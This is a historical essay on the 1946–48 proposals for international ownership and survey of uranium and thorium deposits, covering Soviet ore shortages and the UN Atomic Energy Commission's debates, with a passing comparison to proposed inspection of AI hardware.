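# International ownership of uranium and surveys of Soviet territory: the sovereignty dispute over atomic control and its comparison with AI inspection

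## Why uranium ore mattered in 1945, and who had it

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and send surveyors into every country to look for unreported deposits. The Soviet Union refused to let it in, and Soviet diplomats called the plan a breach of sovereignty. The United Nations debated it for two years, and by 1948 the talks had reached deadlock. Both American demands, ownership and surveys, rested on the belief that no country could build an atomic bomb without uranium and that rich uranium ore lay in only a few places. Recent proposals to inspect AI chips and data centres start from a comparable belief about scarce hardware. A bomb did require uranium, but the belief that rich ore was scarce was less well founded. The United States and Britain had been acting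 on that belief in secret since 1944 by buying all the ore they could.

### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) explains the process for a lay reader. Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron (an uncharged particle from inside a nucleus) hits a uranium-235 atom, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. A uranium-238 atom tends to absorb the neutron instead and then turns into plutonium, a man-made element that can also be used in a bomb.

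Uranium-235 and plutonium explode only when enough of either material comes together very fast. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. The amount needed is called the critical mass. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev puts it at roughly 25 to 40 kilograms for uranium-235 and somewhat less for plutonium.

There are two ways to get that much, and both begin with miners digging ore, a mill concentrating it and a refinery turning the concentrate into metal or a uranium compound. In the first, the uranium goes to a separation plant. The two kinds of uranium behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by their small difference in weight. Engineers at the Tennessee plants pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes, which the lighter atoms cross more easily.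 They also bent beams of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a sharper curve. In the second, the uranium goes to a reactor. Operators load uranium cylinders into channels in a large block of graphite, which slows the neutrons so that uranium-238 absorbs fewer of them. After about three months, they remove the cylinders and extract the plutonium by ordinary chemistry, which works because plutonium is a different element from uranium.

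The reactor route needs a lot of uranium at the start, at least 150 tonnes for an industrial graphite reactor according to Medvedev. The reactor uses up very little of it. The spent metal still holds 0.69 per cent uranium-235, down from 0.71 per cent, so it can then go to a separation plant.

Thorium mattered because it could stretch a supply of uranium: given a fair amount of uranium to start with, a reactor can turn thorium into bomb material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American study of early 1946 that first proposed international ownership of ore, described thorium as slightly more abundant than uranium but unable to sustain a chain reaction by itself, or with any natural material except uranium. Perfect control of uranium would therefore have been enough. The report included thorium in its proposed controls as a margin for error, since a country that got a substantial amount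 of uranium past the controls could use it with thorium to make dangerous quantities of bomb material.

The same study judged that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth for the foreseeable future. Hydrogen bombs followed within seven years, but they need a fission bomb to set them off, so the study's conclusion about uranium still held.

### Who held the ore

In April 1945 Groves knew of only three moderately substantial sources: the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado Plateau in the western United States. The Congo deposits were by far the largest and richest. Ore from the Congo and Canada generally contained a ton of uranium per fifty to a hundred tons. The Colorado ore was much poorer. In *Proposed program for and present status of the Geological Survey's investigation*, government geologists Butler, Killeen and colleagues estimated that there were about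 a million tons of it at 0.14 per cent uranium, or 1,400 tons of metal.

Some Congo ore had crossed the Atlantic before the Manhattan Project existed. According to a passage from Groves's memoir reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The most important source of uranium ore during the war years*, the mining company shipped more than 1,250 tons to a Staten Island warehouse in the autumn of 1940. The Americans and British went to the Belgian government for the rest. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, a joint purchasing body, to secure uranium and thorium outside their own territory. Groves chaired it, and each country provided half of its $25 million budget. That September Belgium agreed to sell a large quantity at once and to accept controls on Congo ore for a further ten years. The Belgian letter, published in the U.S. State Department's *The Belgian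 Minister for Foreign Affairs*, provides for a contract covering about 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide. This is equivalent to about 1,460 tons of metal, slightly more than the whole known Colorado reserve.

The Trust worked from a secret worldwide survey of deposits, code-named Murray Hill. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to keep the cost from Congress. Even Britain went short of uranium for a time. A British note in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records a July 1945 decision to use all of the Trust's uranium for American weapons while the war lasted.

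Groves gave figures for the result in a letter of 3 December 1945, which the State Department later printed as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*. The letter divides the world into the "Trust group", the countries whose supplies the Trust's members owned or had secured, and all other countries.

| Class of deposit | Trust group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
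| Large lower-grade uranium deposits, fit for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade uranium deposits, ten or more years away, ignoring cost | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |
| Thorium | about 65% (India, Brazil) | about 35% |

Groves called these figures rough approximations. They were based on the assumption that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project. He warned that complete control of the world's supply was impossible, and asked that the figures stay secret even from American citizens, who might try to profit from them.

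The Trust still kept trying to gain control of foreign deposits. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record a December 1945 meeting of the American, British and Canadian body that supervised the Trust. Groves reported that the Indian state of Travancore had stopped mining its thorium-bearing sands while the British negotiated, that the Trust was seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium, and that it was time to start buying under an agreement with Brazil. He then asked the committee to restate its policy of exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were, and the committee agreed. The Secretary of War saw no alternative, at least until the powers reached some wider arrangement. The United States was therefore still working towards an Anglo-American monopoly in the month before the United Nations took up atomic energy, though it would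 soon propose common ownership of the world's ore.

In the later 1940s Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the Communist physicist who headed French atomic research, complained that the Americans had cornered the supply of marketable uranium. A Communist senator in Brussels asked where the Congo's uranium was going. According to Time, the Belgian premier, Paul-Henri Spaak, would say only that the wartime agreement was still in force and that Belgium would revise it in line with whatever the United Nations decided.

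*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected prospectors to find many new sources of uranium, but held that high concentrations occur only under very special geological conditions, which would keep the area to be surveyed fairly small. American geologists were already collecting evidence that complicated this view. Butler and colleagues began by recording any rock with more than 0.005 per cent uranium, but had to raise the threshold when they found that such rock ran to billions of tons. Florida's phosphate beds alone held an estimated 525,000 tons of uranium, at a concentration of 0.015 per cent. By April 1951 McKelvey, Page and colleagues were writing in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium* that few if any elements become concentrated under a wider variety of conditions. They still found ore above half a per cent mainly in veins, and still expected the United States to import most of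 its supply. Because rich ore was rare but poor ore was nearly everywhere, the usefulness of a survey depended on how poor an ore a determined government would mine.

### What Groves told Washington about Soviet ore

Groves thought Soviet ore was very poor. He told the December meeting that there was no evidence of any high-grade deposit in the Soviet Union. In his letter, he called Soviet resources "far inferior" to the Trust's and said they would probably stay in the ground unless the Soviets completely disregarded production costs.

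This opinion fed into forecasts of when the Soviets would have their first bomb. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that Groves gave three different estimates in three months of 1945. In September he told the War Department that it would take about eight years of major effort, or up to ten at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, with 20 more likely. Industry was a large part of his reasoning. The Tennessee site alone employed about 79,000 people in April 1945, counting builders and operators. Vince Houghton writes in War on the Rocks that industrialists who had built the American plants persuaded Groves that the Soviets would need at least a decade to copy one. As late as June 1948, Groves wrote in a magazine that even with the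 full Manhattan Project blueprints, the Soviets would have needed at least ten years to build a bomb.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Forecasters with less secret information had come closer to that date. In October 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard estimated it would take six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. A CIA history of the episode traces the official estimate to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They hardly changed that estimate before the test.

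Gordin's explanation is fairly kind to Groves. The obstacles Groves listed, including the shortage of uranium, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. He left out a ruler who could drive a ruined economy towards one goal regardless of cost, and Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which he knew more about than anyone. Groves also made a mistake about ore. In his letter he considered deposits inside the Soviet Union and possible finds in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but did not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany. Moscow had secretly secured the Czechoslovak supply ten days before he signed the letter.

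### The Soviet shortage and how it ended

The Soviet Union was short of uranium. Soviet scientists had known of radioactive ore in Central Asia for decades, but it was low-grade and scattered, and the state saw little use for it. Robynne Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, puts the national stock at 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, asked for 200 tonnes of pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one. Medvedev reports that Kurchatov started with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. Donkeys carried ore down mountain tracks to the mill in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms.

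In December 1944 Stalin handed the mines to the NKVD, the secret police, under Lavrenty Beria. The following spring the NKVD counted only 430 tons of available ore. In May 1945 the government merged the Central Asian mines and mills into an enterprise called Combine No. 6. According to Medvedev, it processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of 1945, 35,000 tonnes in 1946 and 176,000 tonnes in 1947. The 1945 ore yielded seven tonnes of concentrate, and the 1947 ore yielded 66 tonnes, enough for almost 25 tonnes of metal. At the 1947 rate, each tonne of uranium metal took about 7,000 tonnes of ore, and producing the first load for Kurchatov's industrial reactor would have taken six years.

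The first Soviet plutonium production reactor was able to start up in 1948 because most of its uranium came from abroad. Part was German stock that Soviet teams found in June 1945, after American troops had carried off about 1,100 tons of the uranium that Germany had seized in Belgium. Much of the rest came from mines in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Bohemia and Saxony. The Red Army occupied the old radium mines at Jáchymov, on the Czechoslovak side, in August 1945. On 23 November, the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer, though the text never used the word uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the terms closely resembled those of the Anglo-American agreement with Belgium, which Soviet intelligence probably knew about. The deposits on the Saxon side, in the Soviet occupation zone, were even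 richer. Imports began to lose their decisive importance only in 1950, when the Soviet Combine No. 6 was handling more than 600,000 tonnes of ore a year. At the start of 1953, they still made up almost half the uranium going into new reactors.

Much of the labour was forced. By August 1945 the Central Asian combine had 2,295 prisoners, whom the NKVD had picked from other camps for their experience in mining or chemistry, and it was also bringing in deported Crimean Tatars. In 1950, 7,210 of its 18,000 workers were prisoners. From 1947 the police also built uranium mines in the Kolyma region of the far north-east, inside a camp system for prisoners whom the state never expected to release. Medvedev counts nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war in the Czechoslovak and German mines in 1948. Zeman's figures for Jáchymov that year include 3,563 German prisoners of war among 7,966 employees, and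 Czechoslovak convicts began to arrive in 1949. Conditions varied, and Zeman mentions very good wages at Jáchymov in the early years. *A Gulag in the Erzgebirge?* (Murdock, 2014) examines whether the word "gulag" suits the Saxon mines.

Secrecy was as strict as the labour regime, and the uranium towns stayed secret until 1991. Moldavian deportees had the right to go home from 1948, but officials illegally held those at Combine No. 6 "for reasons of security", because the deportees knew where the uranium was. A foreign survey party in Central Asia in 1946 would have found poor ore, prison camps, and proof of how little uranium Stalin had.

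### The General Assembly resolution of 24 January 1946

International inspection of uranium mines came up at the United Nations almost by accident. On 17 January 1946 Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, told the General Assembly in London that his country wanted none of its uranium to go into weapons of mass destruction. Reuters also reported that he had proposed international inspection of mines. Alarmed, his prime minister cabled the next day to remind him that Czechoslovakia had obligations to the Soviet Union that had to remain secret. Masaryk offered to resign, but protested that the Soviet delegates had made a show of applauding him.

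A week after the speech the Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints its mandate, which was to make specific proposals for four things:

- exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to the extent necessary to ensure its peaceful use
- elimination of atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
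- effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that did not

The work was to proceed in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The resolution did not mention ore or specify what would have to be inspected or who would own it.

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission first met in New York on 14 June 1946. It included every state on the Security Council, plus Canada. Its first members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belgium, South Africa and Czechoslovakia, which between them had some of the most important uranium deposits in the world, had no seat. The commission could decide by majority vote, but it could only make recommendations. Its reports went to the Security Council, where each of the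 five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, had a veto.

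## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan to own and survey the world's ore, January to March 1946

The United States began work on its proposals before the United Nations had a commission to receive them. On 7 January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee of five to study controls on atomic energy, chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson. The other members were Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had both directed American military research during the war, and John McCloy, a lawyer who had recently left the War Department. The committee soon decided that it could not discuss safeguards without a plan to apply them to, and on 23 January it appointed five consultants to draft one. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed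 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, describes how the consultants had expected only to list alternatives and recommend none. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, spent days with geologists and engineers, and after about a month agreed on the essentials of one plan. They finished on 16 March, after two rounds of discussion with Acheson's committee. The consultants called the plan "a place to begin", and all five members of the committee, including Groves, signed a letter recommending it as a framework. Byrnes did not adopt it as policy, but the State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for public discussion.

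### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants started from the obvious idea of 1945, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. They gave it up because atomic power and atomic bombs require most of the same steps. If every state may run mines, reactors and separation plants as long as it promises not to make bombs, an inspector has to work out what the owner intends to do with the product.

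*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* devotes several pages to the practical difficulties of inspection. The consultants had worked through them with an Army technical committee under Manson Benedict, a chemist from the firm that designed the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. They concluded that every stage from ore to weapon would need some control, and that no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant under national management would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also expected a force that only policed others to fall behind the science and so be unable to look for processes it didn't know about. They thought Americans would find a crowd of privileged foreigners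 asking questions in factories as obnoxious as anyone else would.

As Wu (1972) observes in *The Baruch Plan*, most of this case is political and organisational. (Bernard Baruch was the American negotiator who took an amended version of the plan to the United Nations that June.) The consultants themselves called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty", because a state that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a motive to start its own secret programme, whatever it has signed. This seems the weaker half of the argument, because good inspection could calm suspicion as well as provoke it, a possibility the consultants hardly considered.

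On uranium ore, though, the Acheson–Lilienthal report had a strong case. It said that states were already competing for uranium, and that this rivalry was more powerful than the one over oil. It gave no examples, and said that security had kept some of the facts out of print. Groves could have supplied several examples. He told the Anglo-American committee in December 1945, according to minutes later published by the U.S. State Department, that there was a trend towards nationalising uranium throughout the world. He added that the Trust meant to extract high-grade ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years.

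### The operation, not the motive

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* uses a uranium mine as its first illustration of a remedy. If a treaty let every state mine uranium for peaceful purposes, the danger would be diversion, the secret removal of material from a declared site. A mine looks the same whether it supplies power stations, a bomb programme or both. To catch diversion, inspectors would have to follow the ore through the mill and the refinery and reconcile the accounts at each step.

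If the treaty lets only an international body mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine violates it. Other governments don't have to wait for evidence of where the ore is going or argue about the owner's intentions. "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", the consultants wrote, and they compared the opening of such a mine to a red light. They applied the same rule to separation plants and to reactors that make plutonium, but a mine gives the earliest warning. Wu counts the early warning as an added advantage, since other states would have time to act before the violator had a bomb.

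The ownership rule made a violation easy to recognise once somebody had seen it, but it did not help anyone find one. The consultants were not quite consistent about how hard a violation would be to find. In an early chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they allowed that a state might conceal even a vast bomb effort. Later they wrote that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, should be impossible to hide because it involved so many large and peculiar undertakings. Both statements can be true if outsiders are able to notice at least one of those undertakings, such as a mine or a plant that uses an enormous amount of electricity. Outsiders would not be able to do so in a country that admitted almost no foreigners. The ownership rule therefore depended on a right of access, and the consultants asked for one.

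### What the Authority would own and run

The Atomic Development Authority's first task was to bring the world's uranium and thorium under its complete control, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives it these powers over them:

- to own the deposits wherever they occur "in useful quantities", or to control them under effective leases
- to conduct all the mining
- to own and operate the refineries that turn ore into metal or salts
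- to own the stockpiles
- to sell by-products such as vanadium and radium, and to supply the small existing commercial demand for uranium and thorium
- to survey the world continuously for new deposits, and to look for ways of recovering uranium and thorium from poor sources

Even if the Authority leased the ground and a state kept legal title to it, the Authority would still do all the mining and own the ore. The consultants also put prospecting, along with mining and refining, on their list of activities too dangerous for states to carry on, so a government's own geologists could not lawfully look for uranium.

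Licensing was a separate, much lighter system that did not apply to mines. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reserved it for installations that could not contribute to a bomb, whatever their operators intended. Small research reactors qualified, as did reactors for making radioactive tracers and some power reactors, provided that they ran on "denatured" nuclear fuel. Denaturing meant mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope of the same element that makes the material unsuitable for bombs and that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. A state that wanted such a reactor would submit its design, obtain a licence and lease the fuel from the Authority, whose staff would visit from time to time. Uranium ore has no denatured form and can be put to peaceful or military use, so the report classed mining as dangerous even though a mine alone is far from enough to make a weapon.

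The safety of the licensed reactors also depended on controlling ore. An operator could make new bomb material by slipping ordinary uranium or thorium into a reactor, so the consultants wanted designs with no room for either. A state with a hidden mine would have had the uranium to try this. Denaturing was also a weaker barrier than some readers supposed. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, issued a clarification on 9 April that now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build plants for removing the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year unless other states could be reasonably sure that no such plants already existed.

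The consultants left some large questions to the future negotiators: how the Authority should compensate states and private owners for the reserves it took over, which mines it should run if it did not need the output of them all, and who would pay for it at the start. They said that practical answers existed but did not work them out. Choosing which mines to run also meant deciding which countries would have a uranium industry.

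The Authority could not defend its property against the country around it, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposed a "strategic balance", in which plants and stockpiles would be spread among the nations so that a state which seized those on its soil would gain no lead over the others. The consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to produce bombs in quantities that mattered. The Authority could choose where to build plants but not where to mine, so it could have balanced ore only by moving it. The consultants noted that the charter might limit its freedom to do that in its early years. States would still have competed over ore under this scheme, but inside the Authority, in arguments over sites and stocks.

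### The survey

The Authority would need to send geologists and mining engineers into its members' territory to survey for ore. The consultants expected rich ore in only a few kinds of place, so they thought the charter might limit this access from the start, and they hoped the need for it would shrink further as surveyors ruled areas out. But they also required that the Authority always be able to return to any region and survey it again in the light of new knowledge. A government reading the plan in 1946 would therefore have had to assume that it could never permanently close any part of its territory to the Authority.

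The survey was also the main exception to the consultants' dislike of inspection. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that an "army of inspectors roaming the earth" would provide no security. They expected to need systematic or large-scale inspection only for controlling raw materials, and they admitted that the geological survey was "in a sense inspection". For other activities, the Authority's staff would learn what was happening by working in the plants. Staff could not learn this way in regions where the Authority had no mine, which is where a clandestine mine would most likely be.

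Ore control also came first in time. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it was the one job the Authority had to start before any of its other work could succeed. The charter might require a certificate that source material (uranium and thorium in ore, concentrate or metal) was under satisfactory control before the Authority took on certain other functions. The report left the American government to decide when the United States would stop making bombs. Foreign surveyors might therefore be at work in Soviet Central Asia while the United States was still adding to its stockpile, and Soviet diplomats would object to this order of events.

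The consultants admitted that making a survey both reliable and "not prohibitively difficult" was a major technical problem, and American experience supported their view. In January 1947, after more than three years of searching for radioactive ores at home, with no foreign government to obstruct them, American geologists still lacked a complete evaluation of the country's uranium. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Present investigations of radioactive raw materials by the Geological Survey* (1947) is a request for an expanded programme to provide one.

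Some geologists and metallurgists thought in 1946 that inspection could control raw materials without changing who owned them. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A conference report on international inspection of radioactive mineral production* (1946), a committee of specialists under Paul F. Kerr considered the inspection of mines. New discoveries were the hardest part even for those who favoured inspection, because a government could easily conceal one. Ownership would not have solved that problem either, since the Authority could not own a deposit it did not know about.

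### How much ore one bomb needs

How easily a state could hide a mine depends on how much ore it has to dig, and that is possible to estimate. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon and its scientists, the Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kg of enriched uranium, and the Oak Ridge plants typically reached 80 to 89 per cent uranium-235. At the lower figure the bomb held about 51 kg of uranium-235. At the natural share of 0.71 per cent, that is the amount in 7.2 tonnes of natural uranium. No separation plant extracts all of it. If the plant recovers half, it needs twice as much:

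51 kg ÷ 0.0071 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 14,400 kg, or 14.4 tonnes of uranium

These inputs are rough. At 89 per cent enrichment the answer rises to 16 tonnes. The 50 per cent recovery is an assumption, and a plant that recovered 70 per cent would need only about 10 tonnes. A bomb with only 25 kg of uranium-235, the bottom of Medvedev's range for a critical mass, would need 7 tonnes. These figures all fall within about a factor of two of each other, and the grade of the ore matters far more.

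| Ore | Uranium content | Ore for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally rich pitchblende | 65% | 22 tonnes |
| Ordinary Congo or Canadian ore | 1–2% | 720–1,440 tonnes |
| Poor ore | 0.2% | 7,200 tonnes |
| Colorado Plateau ore | 0.14% | 10,300 tonnes |
| Florida phosphate | 0.015% | 96,000 tonnes |
| Soviet Central Asian ore, at the yield of 1947 | 1 tonne of metal from about 7,000 tonnes of ore | about 100,000 tonnes |

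The first five rows exclude losses in mining and milling, so they are minimums. The last row includes real losses, which were evidently severe. The 65 per cent figure may refer to oxide rather than metal, since miners usually quoted oxide. In that case, the ore is about 55 per cent uranium and one bomb takes 26 tonnes.

A single railway wagon could carry 22 tonnes. A state with a pocket of ore that rich would hardly need an ordinary mine, and a survey party could pass close by without noticing the work. At 0.2 per cent, the state would have to dig about 20 tonnes a day for a year, mill it, and dispose of nearly all of it as waste. That would still be a small mine, which a visitor might mistake for something else. At Soviet yields, the state would have to dig about 275 tonnes a day, with a correspondingly larger workforce.

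The consultants, however, were worried about a programme large enough to pose a threat, not a single bomb. An industrial graphite reactor alone needed at least 150 tonnes of uranium to start. That would take 75,000 tonnes of ore containing 0.2 per cent uranium, but only about 230 tonnes of ore containing 65 per cent. A state with rich ore could hide enough for a reactor fairly easily, but one with poor ore would have to keep outsiders away from the mining district altogether, as the Soviet government did.

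The same arithmetic supports the case for ownership. A lawful national mine producing 100 tonnes of uranium a year could supply a bomb if only about 14 per cent of one year's output went unaccounted for. An inspector who visited occasionally might miss that. An Authority that ran the mine would be much more likely to notice, because it would keep the accounts. The consultants also wanted it to leave alone any deposits that were too hard to audit.

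### Poor ore, by-products and old stocks

The plan was designed around mines that exist to produce uranium from fairly rich ore, and it was on weaker ground elsewhere.

Poor ore was the difficulty that Washington knew most about. When Groves reported on the very low-grade deposits in the Soviet Union and Argentina, the Anglo-American committee took comfort in the view that working them would require a revolution in extraction technique. The Soviet Union managed without one, by using prison labour and ignoring the cost. Poor ore requires a bigger mine than rich ore but occurs in far more places, and by 1951 McKelvey and colleagues were mapping it in American phosphate, shale, coal and lignite. If a determined government would mine such rock, surveyors could rule out very little territory, and the consultants had little basis for their hope that access would narrow. They had foreseen some of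 this, since they told the Authority to study recovery from poor sources and kept its right to return. But they never said what grade of rock counted as a "useful" quantity, and so left unclear how much of the world the Authority would have to own.

By-product uranium was a worse problem for the argument because it removed the warning that the opening of a mine was supposed to give. Phosphate was mined lawfully and openly for fertiliser, so a new phosphate mine would not show whether the chemical plant next door was also extracting uranium. Finding out would require examining how the owner ran a legitimate business, which the consultants had designed their rule to avoid. The Authority would have had to either take over the phosphate industry or inspect it.

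The problem was realistic in 1946, since Canada's uranium had itself begun as a by-product. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021) describes how the Eldorado company mined pitchblende at Great Bear Lake for its radium, which its refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, began to extract in 1933. Uranium oxide was a sideline until an American official came to buy some in 1941. American geologists also looked for uranium in other industries' material. From 1943 the U.S. Geological Survey scanned most of the samples it had collected from ordinary mines, mills and smelters for radioactivity, including samples from waste heaps and flue dust. In the plan's defence, a state would have to process about 96,000 tonnes of phosphate rock for a single bomb, and would still need a separation plant.

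Stocks already above ground were the hardest to find, because a geological survey finds only unmined deposits. The Canadian mine had been shut for months when the American buyer came in 1941, and it did not reopen until August 1942. Andrews and colleagues also mention that the French resistance moved 8 tons of uranium oxide to Morocco in 1940, where it stayed out of German reach for the rest of the war. That oxide held about half the 14.4 tonnes of uranium needed for one bomb on the estimate above. As metal, the full 14.4 tonnes would take up less than one cubic metre.

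The consultants proposed giving the Authority title to all stockpiles and suggested an interim system for recording mining operations. Neither measure would reveal ore that a government had already mined and not declared, and the amount that might be missing grew with every year of delay. The United States was adding to that amount through the Trust, whose policy was to empty the Congo deposits as fast as it could.

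The consultants claimed only that controls on uranium and thorium would remain valid for "the next decade or two". Four years later Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission whether the technical basis of international control still held. Pike replied in *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Pike)* that no one had discovered an alternative raw material to uranium and thorium. If an American project to generate neutrons without a reactor succeeded, thorium might become usable without natural uranium and would then need controls as strict as uranium's. The more serious changes, which control of the mines would not have addressed, were that the Soviet Union had made atomic weapons and that the United States had accumulated a large stock of plutonium and uranium-235.

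## How the United Nations commission rewrote ownership and surveys, June 1946 to May 1948

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposals to the UN Atomic Energy Commission at its first meeting, on 14 June 1946. He kept the Atomic Development Authority and its surveys but was less definite than the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants about who would own the mines. Over the next fifteen months, the commission replaced the demand for international ownership of ore in the ground with a claim to own ore once it was mined. It also turned a loosely worded right to survey into detailed rules for flights, ground parties and warrants. Most of the commission's members backed the result, known as the majority plan.

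### Baruch's raw-materials clause

The second of the fourteen points in Baruch's speech covers raw materials. One of the Authority's earliest jobs would be to gather complete and accurate information on the world's uranium and thorium and to "bring them under its dominion". The exact form of control for each type of deposit would depend on the geology, the methods of mining and refining, and the economics.

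"Dominion" could mean ownership, a lease or only a power to regulate. Baruch was more exact about the later stages. The Authority had to manage any plant that made dangerous quantities of nuclear fuel and own what the plant produced, but he never said that it had to own mines. Several of his advisers came from finance and mining, and some of them, including the mining engineer Fred Searls, doubted that an international body should own mines. By using the looser word, Baruch left the question to the negotiators. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with each country's economic plans and existing business arrangements, which was hard to reconcile with taking over its mines.

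Baruch was much firmer about surveys, which he wanted to be continuous. Part of his reason was that nobody could draw up fair plans for producing and distributing uranium until everyone knew where it was. He also expected prospecting to serve as policing, because geologists looking for new ore would notice secret mining. He called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan" and repeated the consultants' argument that dangerous work by anyone except the Authority would be an unmistakable warning. For mines, though, that argument works only if nobody else may run one, and his own clause left open whether others could.

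### Why the delegates thought inspection was enough at a mine

The commission began with the rival political proposals and made little progress, so it asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. According to Wu, they reported in October 1946 that they had found nothing in the available science to suggest that effective control was impossible, and they were hopeful that safeguards at mines would not be too difficult. A committee of delegates then held informal talks on every stage from mine to reactor. Its conclusions fill much of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's First Report, of 31 December 1946. The delegates offered them as parts of a future plan and called the body that would apply them the "international control agency", replacing Baruch's name for it.

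Under general finding 2 of that report, control had to run from the time uranium and thorium ores "are severed from the ground" until the nuclear fuel was used. Agency ownership of mines and of ore still in the ground was "not to be regarded as mandatory", but the delegates did not forbid it. They also separated management from ownership, so the agency could run a plant without owning it.

The technical case for this is in a chapter on declared mines, meaning mines that a state has reported to the agency. A few pounds of nuclear fuel take many tons of ore, so a miner who takes home a lump of pitchblende does not matter. Inspectors need to catch only large or systematic theft, and mining companies already have ways of catching that. They post guards at the exits, weigh what enters and leaves the mill, assay it (measure its metal content) and reconcile the figures, mainly to find out whether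 the mill is wasting ore. The delegates thought that at the simplest mines, inspectors could just examine and verify the company's own figures. Governments had long supervised precious-metal mines this way, where even very small losses matter.

Under the UN Atomic Energy Commission's conditions, inspectors needed unrestricted access to all equipment and every phase of the work, complete independence from the local managers, and their own means of weighing and analysing samples. If they could not rely on the company's figures, they could redo the measurements in a separate laboratory serving several mines. They would also compare each shipment's weight and assay on leaving the mill with those on arrival. The delegates expected the inspectors to be few compared with the workforce, and thought an experienced engineer could lead a team after a short course.

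The chapter describes several weak spots. An open-pit mine has no shaft where a guard can stand, so the agency would have to guard the whole area and, if feasible, fence it. Waste heaps from old mines, mills and chemical plants might together hold a good deal of uranium. In most mines, sampling the ore body to estimate how much was left would be too inaccurate to serve as a check. A company's accounts track material closely over a long period but can be wrong over a short one. Thorium was harder to guard than uranium, because much of it lies in beach sands that can stretch for hundreds of miles and that people can dig with simple equipment. The delegates worried less about thorium, since a state cannot make nuclear fuel from it without uranium.

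By a rough calculation, if the manager of the mine in the earlier example, which produces 100 tonnes of uranium a year, rigged the samples so that the books missed 5 per cent, he would need nearly three years to collect the 14.4 tonnes for one Hiroshima-type bomb. At 1 per cent he would need more than fourteen years. In a country with ten such mines, an error of 1 per cent at each would add up to a bomb's worth in about seventeen months. Inspection at mines could therefore keep diversion slow, but measurements would have to be very accurate in a country that produced a lot of uranium.

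At later stages the delegates asked for more.

| Stage | Control that the First Report considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection and guards, with full access and independent weighing and assay |
| Refineries and metal plants | The same, plus power to shut the plant for a clean-up and stocktaking and to insist on efficient working |
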